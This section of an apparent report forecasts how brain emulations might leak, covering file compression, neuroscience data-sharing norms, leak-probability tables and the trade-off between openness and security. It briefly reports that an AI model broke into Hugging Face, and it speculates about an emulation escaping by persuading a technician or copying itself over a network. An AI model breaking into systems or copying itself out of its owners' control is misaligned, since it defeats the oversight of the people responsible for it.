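### Whether emulations would shrink as language models did

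Quantising LLaMA to four bits cut it to about a quarter of its size, but quantising an emulation would shrink it much less. In a language model's tables, a weight's position shows what it connects, so the file needs no addresses. A mouse's brain contains only about one in 22,000 of the possible connections between its neurons, so a full table would be almost entirely zeros, and a list of the actual connections with their addresses is far smaller. But the addresses take up 8 of the 12 bytes in each row, so rounding the connection strengths from 32 bits to four would shrink the mouse file only from 2.6 terabytes to 1.9.

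The addresses can also be compressed, and without losing anything. A program can group the rows by sending neuron, so that it stores each sender's address only once, and then record which neurons that sender reaches. Choosing *k* receivers from *N* neurons takes about

*k* × log₂(*eN* / *k*) bits,

where *e* is about 2.718. For a mouse, *N* is 70 million and *k* is about 3,100, which works out at 16 bits per connection. With a four-bit strength, each connection takes 2.5 bytes, and the whole mouse file takes 0.55 terabytes. Real wiring has patterns, such as neurons connecting more often to their neighbours, so a clever program could probably do better.

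Four bits may well be enough to store each synapse's strength. Brains are noisy, so any precision finer than that noise is probably wasted. Estimates collected in the 2008 roadmap range from a quarter of a bit to five bits of information per synapse.

Simpler neuron models would reduce the computing an emulation needs, but not the storage. The roadmap counts how many firing patterns and other features of real neurons two well-known models can reproduce. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, reproduces 19 features and takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces 21 features and takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond.

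An emulation of a particular brain can be compressed only so far, though. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on just 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. His program regenerated the wiring each time it was needed instead of storing it, which worked because any plausible wiring would do. An emulation has to keep the wiring of one individual, including whatever that animal or person has learned, and no general rule can regenerate that.

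The main argument against heavier compression is that it defeats the purpose of an emulation. A scientist who wants to know how a mouse's brain responds to a drug can't rely on a copy with its weaker connections deleted. It would also be hard to tell what the compression had damaged. People can judge a quantised language model by reading its answers, but emulation researchers have few agreed tests. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the most advanced, ZAPBench, which scores predictions of 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish's brain. A compressed emulation could do well on this test and still learn wrongly, or drift away from the original over a day as small errors build up.

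This argument applies much more to careful scientists than to people who download leaked files. The hobbyists who connected a fly's connectome to video games did not need an accurate model of the fly, and Miqu's users were content with rounded weights. If a leaked mouse emulation became popular, people would probably make and share smaller versions, whether or not they were accurate.

Those versions could be worse for the emulated animal. Injured brains can still feel pain, so there is little reason to assume that an emulation that could suffer would stop being able to as soon as it lost some accuracy. A damaged copy might even be in constant distress without its user recognising it. And because smaller copies need less computing power, people could run many more of them.

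### How long size would delay the spread of copies

A mouse emulation would be easy to spread. At 4 megabytes a second, the slower of the torrent speeds in the LLaMA leak, the 2.6-terabyte file would take about eight days to download, and the compressed version less than two. A 10-gigabit connection, which many universities have, could transfer the full file in 35 minutes. No mouse emulation exists yet, but the hardware to run one does. Payne, whose non-profit E11 Bio develops brain-mapping methods, predicted in December 2024 that a complete mouse connectome could be ready within five years. Unless a faithful emulation turns out to need detailed chemistry, its size will offer almost no protection once it exists.

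A minimal human emulation would be much harder to copy over a network. At the slower torrent speed it would take at least nine years. A 10-gigabit connection would cut this to between 11 and 111 days, and several people could each copy a different part. An intruder would have to keep a large transfer going for weeks, so the owner would have a fair chance of noticing and stopping it. A recipient who already had the files could copy them onto 60 to 600 disks of 20 terabytes each and carry the disks out of their own building.

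Running a human emulation would remain the larger obstacle, perhaps for 14 to 29 years, judging by memory prices. But Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's forecast is similar. By then, an emulation's size may offer much less protection than it does today.

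## What the record predicts for emulations shared with vetted researchers

If a mouse emulation is small enough to copy easily, preventing its spread would depend on restricting access. Neuroscientists have little practice at this, because they publish most of the brain maps and models that an emulation would build on.

### What neuroscientists already publish

FlyWire, the Princeton-based project that mapped a female fly's brain, lets anyone use the published versions of its data for non-commercial purposes. *FlyWire Whole-brain Connectome Connectivity Data* (2024) is a 10.6-gigabyte download covering about 130 million synapses. Each file has a checksum, so people can confirm that their copies are exact. Shiu and Spiller (2023) also made the dataset for the whole-brain fly model, *Drosophila Brain Model*, open to everyone.

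The largest mapped piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, is just as easy to get. Amazon and Google host the images at public addresses, and MICrONS Explorer lists eight public versions of the traced cells. According to the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *BossDB Open Neuroimagery Datasets*, people can download the images without an Amazon account. Viewing the data in a browser has more requirements than downloading it, since the interactive *Neuroglancer Views* require a Google account and acceptance of the terms of service. The *Open Access Policy* of the zebrafish project Fish1 encourages independent researchers to correct, analyse and publish from the project's data without making the original team co-authors.

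FlyWire restricts its unpublished data under an arrangement it calls "pre-publication access". Any researcher in a fly neurobiology laboratory may apply, and members may not share information with people outside the approved group. The rules mostly protect researchers' credit for their work. For example, a member who wants to publish findings from unreleased neurons needs the agreement of every laboratory that made more than 10 percent of the edits to them. One of the project's principles is "Cultural norms over formal laws". There appears to be no record of a leak of the unpublished data, but this is weak evidence that norms are enough to prevent leaks, because outsiders had little reason to steal data that would soon be free.

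Existing emulations are already public, so a leak forecast applies only to later emulations of mice and humans, if their owners restrict access. Going by current practice, a team that mapped a whole mouse brain would probably publish the connectome and the simulation code. Restricted access would then protect only the fitted parameters and any saved running state. Zanichelli and colleagues call working out a brain's function from its structure an unsolved challenge, so for now the parameters would be worth guarding. If neuroscientists solve it, outsiders could work out usable parameters from the published map, leaving little to leak.

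*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, concluded that emulations will probably come in the distant future, or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), if they come at all. It added that AI could speed up their arrival. Either way, the people and machines guarding a human emulation may be very different from those that guarded LLaMA.

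### How an emulation would differ from the files that leaked

An emulation would probably go to far fewer people than LLaMA did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting the overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. An owner would have to approve most of those 5,000 to match Meta's 4,000 recipients. The first mouse emulation might go to ten or twenty laboratories, but the list would grow as success attracted newcomers such as drug companies.

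Many of those researchers could also do their work without the files. Few laboratories could afford the machines to run a human emulation, so most would need hosted access anyway. A scientist who wants to silence a group of neurons and watch the effect can send instructions to the owner's machines and get the results back.

Researchers would be harder to persuade to use a hosted mouse emulation, because many universities could afford to run one themselves and might want the files for the same reasons as Mistral's customers. Hosting protects an emulation only if the owner checks what users export, as UK Biobank learned. The emulation may also be unencrypted while it runs. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that cloud services often encrypt data in transit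 but not while their servers process it. Some newer chips can keep memory encrypted during processing, but the owner has to choose them and set them up correctly.

Unvetted staff would be at least as big a problem for emulations as they were for Mistral and UK Biobank. FlyWire's rules are stricter than Mistral's arrangement in that they apply to each individual who sees the data. But a mouse emulation would usually run on a cluster that many research groups share, and cluster administrators can typically read users' files. The need for expensive hardware therefore gives more insiders a chance to copy a mouse emulation, even though it keeps hobbyists away.

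Use of the fly data gives a hint of how much outsiders would want an emulation. FlyWire (2025) counted more than 53,000 users of its online data explorer, *Codex*, between March 2023 and September 2025. That is over ten times the number of people Zanichelli and colleagues place in emulation and its neighbouring fields. Most of these users did little with it. Nineteen searches were enough to put someone among the 10,000 most active users, while the top 100 made at least 44 percent of all 1.5 million searches. A mouse emulation would probably also attract many curious users but few persistent ones, and it couldn't write or draw for them as the leaked AI models could.

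A human emulation could work for whoever ran it. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib about Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* argued that, without moral or legal barriers, the people who control emulations could choose to enslave them. A leak would give that choice to anyone with enough hardware. If artificial general intelligence comes first, ordinary AI could do most of the same work more cheaply, and demand for emulation labor might nearly disappear. Some people would still want one particular person, for that person's memories or out of obsession or spite, and no substitute would satisfy them. This kind of demand is easy to imagine because the recorded misuse of the leaked Stable Diffusion was fake pornography of real celebrities.

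Whether recipients expect a public release would depend on the species. Neuroscientists usually publish their data eventually, so a restricted mouse emulation might resemble Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, whose recipients knew that a public release was coming. The owner of a human emulation would probably never plan to publish it, and should tell recipients so at the start, because researchers used to open data may otherwise assume that nobody would mind if they shared it.

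Tracing a leak should be easier with an emulation than it was with LLaMA. A mouse brain has about 220 billion connections, so an owner could mark each recipient's copy by adding 10,000 false ones in different places, only one for every 22 million real connections. If the false connections were about as strong as real ones, they would probably survive quantisation, which rarely removes an ordinary connection. Two recipients who compared their copies could find and delete the differences, so the method works best against someone acting alone. A leaker who was identified would also have trouble finding another job in a field of 500 people, and few leakers of AI models risked that much.

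### Whether moral concern would prevent leaks or cause them

Recipients may guard an emulation more carefully than a language model because it might be a person. Shawn Presser helped spread LLaMA believing that such models were not yet dangerous, and he may well have been right. A neuroscientist would find it harder to be so relaxed about a file that might suffer, especially a copy of a patient or colleague. Sandberg told the technology site Gizmodo that emulations might have rights and yet "have existences not worth experiencing". The same article warned that people could bootleg digital minds.

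UK Biobank's experience is a reason to doubt that such concern would be enough. Its data describe real people, yet researchers have posted them online dozens of times. Most of these postings were accidents, and a researcher who cares about participants can still upload the wrong folder.

Mice may not get much sympathy either. The Econlib post argued that empathy exists mainly to help people cooperate with one another, so people feel only mild empathy for other animals, mostly for the larger mammals. This is speculation about evolution, but the exclusion of laboratory mice from the US Animal Welfare Act is consistent with it.

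Moral concern could also lead someone to leak an emulation. A student might believe that the laboratory is tormenting an emulated mouse and find that no regulator is responsible for it. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that the United States lacked a good system for protecting whistleblowers, though he was thinking mainly of government employees. The student might then go public, but recordings of the experiments would prove the point just as well, and posting the emulation would give it to strangers who might treat it worse.

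Another motive is rescue, which has sometimes led activists to take animals out of laboratories. Copying an emulation leaves the original where it was, so it rescues nobody. That is a good reason not to leak the files, but an angry or frightened person may not think of it.

A human emulation might also try to escape by persuading a sympathetic technician to copy it, or by copying itself if it had network access. Eckersley noted that an emulation could make as many copies of itself as its resources allowed. None of the leaked AI models is known to have played any part in its own leak, so the base rate doesn't account for this route. It is also debatable whether people should prevent such escapes. If the emulation is a person held against its will, escape may be justified, even though its owner would count it as a leak.

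On balance, moral concern probably makes leaks of human emulations less likely, because most recipients would recognise that a leak could harm a person. Such concern may make little difference for mouse emulations.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand recipients

If *N* recipients each hold an emulation's files for *t* years and each leak them at a yearly rate of *r*, the chance of at least one leak is, as before, 1 − exp(−*rNt*). With ten recipients, five years and a rate of 0.001, or one leak for every thousand recipient-years, *rNt* is 0.05 and the chance is about 5 percent.

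The rate is an illustration, not an estimate. It is lower than the 0.003 to 0.005 calculated from the AI models with usable figures, because an emulation's owner would probably choose recipients more carefully than Meta did. It is higher than the rate of data sales at UK Biobank. The table also shows the results if the rate is ten times too high or too low.

| Recipients | *r* = 0.0001 | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 |
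|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Ten recipients might be a close collaboration, and a thousand is about twice the number of people now working directly on emulation. The same percentages recur because the risk depends only on the product of the three numbers, so having ten times as many recipients adds as much risk as having recipients who are ten times more likely to leak.

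An owner can also solve for *N*, the number of recipients to approve. To keep the chance of a leak over five years below 10 percent, *N* must be less than −ln(0.9) / (*rt*), where ln is the natural logarithm. That allows 21 recipients at the middle rate, 210 at the lowest and two at the highest. If *r* is the rate for one person, each person with access counts towards the limit, even if several work in the same laboratory.

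Nobody knows which column is right, and this uncertainty raises the forecast for a small group. If the three rates are equally likely, the chance of a leak with ten recipients is the average of 0.5, 5 and 39 percent, which is about 15 percent, or three times the figure for the middle rate. Most of that 15 percent comes from the possibility that recipients are much less reliable than the owner hopes. For a thousand recipients, the uncertainty lowers the forecast from 99 percent to about 80 percent.

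These figures exclude theft from the owner. At the 2 percent yearly chance of intrusion used as an example in the discussion of NovelAI, an owner who shared with nobody would have a 10 percent chance of a leak over five years. Sharing with ten recipients at the middle rate would raise this only to 14 percent. An owner with a small, well-chosen group may therefore gain more from securing its own machines than from vetting the recipients again.

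### How much running time a leak could add

The formula counts a leak as one event, no matter how many people later run the files. The expected harm depends on how much they run them.

Suppose ten laboratories each run one copy of a mouse emulation continuously for five years, giving 50 mouse-years of authorised running time. If the chance of a leak is 5 percent, a leak would have to lead to about 1,000 mouse-years of unauthorised use for the expected unauthorised running time to equal the authorised running time.

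Running 1,000 mouse-years of emulation would cost about $260 million at $30 an hour, the earlier estimate for renting 20 chips. Hobbyists would not spend that much, so the emulation would run mostly in authorised laboratories, and its treatment there would be the first concern for anyone worried about suffering.

But a leaked file stays available while computing gets cheaper. If better software and cheaper memory cut the cost a hundredfold, the same 1,000 mouse-years would cost $2.6 million. About 8,800 people, a sixth of the number who used FlyWire's explorer, could cover that by spending $300 each. Even if a leak were unlikely, the expected unauthorised running time could then exceed that of all the authorised research. That expectation combines a 95 percent chance of no unauthorised use with a small chance of an enormous amount.

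The number of copies matters less for a human emulation, because a single copy in the wrong hands could be a serious wrong. Whoever held it could edit the person, erase them, or restart them repeatedly from the same moment. Even running one slowly may be harmful. Gizmodo's article raised the question of whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact normally with other people. The Fudan University simulation ran up to 119 times slower than a brain. At that speed, an emulated person would take about five days to experience one hour, and a visitor's speech would be far too fast to follow.

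### Openness and computer security

The forecasts so far assume that restricting an emulation is the safer choice. Eckersley and Sandberg questioned this in their 2014 paper on the risk that emulation could cause a catastrophe.

"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It also suggests, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial number of emulations. The paper argues that emulation is comparatively safe if people can protect their processing time from theft, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

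Eckersley's later conversation with Open Philanthropy helps explain why stolen computers would matter so much. A company that grows a thousandfold has to find managers and get its employees to work together. An emulation with a thousand times more computing power could run a thousand times more copies of itself, all with a common goal. A group that was good at breaking into computers could therefore very quickly gain a large and unusually united workforce.

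Eckersley and Sandberg favoured openness if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but not necessarily if they can't. Secure computers are not enough to keep a file restricted, however. LLaMA and Miqu apparently leaked through recipients of their weights, so an owner who wants to restrict an emulation also needs reliable recipients.

The record is much weaker evidence on whether attackers could steal processing time, the risk that worried Eckersley and Sandberg most. The theft of NovelAI's files shows that a small company can fail to protect its most valuable asset, and an AI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Defenders will also have AI, though, and a few known break-ins can't show which side will have the advantage decades from now.

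Openness is most dangerous if computers are deeply insecure, but that is also when restricted access is most likely to fail. Intruders can more easily take the files from the owner and from every recipient, so both *q* and *r* go up. This weakens the case for secrecy, because the choice is then mainly between everyone having the emulation now and everyone having it later.

Delaying a leak has a drawback under Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning about slow processors. If peak processing speed keeps tripling every two years, a leak after five years would put the emulation on processors about 16 times faster than those available at the start. The links between chips, which limit brain simulations more, would be only about 2.3 times faster. Eckersley and Sandberg were discussing the arrival of emulation itself, so applying their reasoning to a leak is a stretch. Five years would also give governments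 time to pass laws and engineers time to improve security, and those benefits could easily outweigh the drawback of faster hardware.

If an owner shares the files with a thousand people, a leak within five years is almost certain at the table's middle rate. Sharing them that widely therefore amounts to publishing them on a date someone else chooses. It would be better to plan a release, or to keep the files and offer hosted access.

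An owner can share some files and withhold others. Eckersley and Sandberg recommended openness for research methods and software, which are useful to other scientists and contain no one's brain data. A laboratory could publish its scanning methods and simulation code, and let outsiders look for security flaws in them, while keeping one person's connectome and parameters on its own machines. Outsiders could then study how the emulation works without being able to run that person's emulation.
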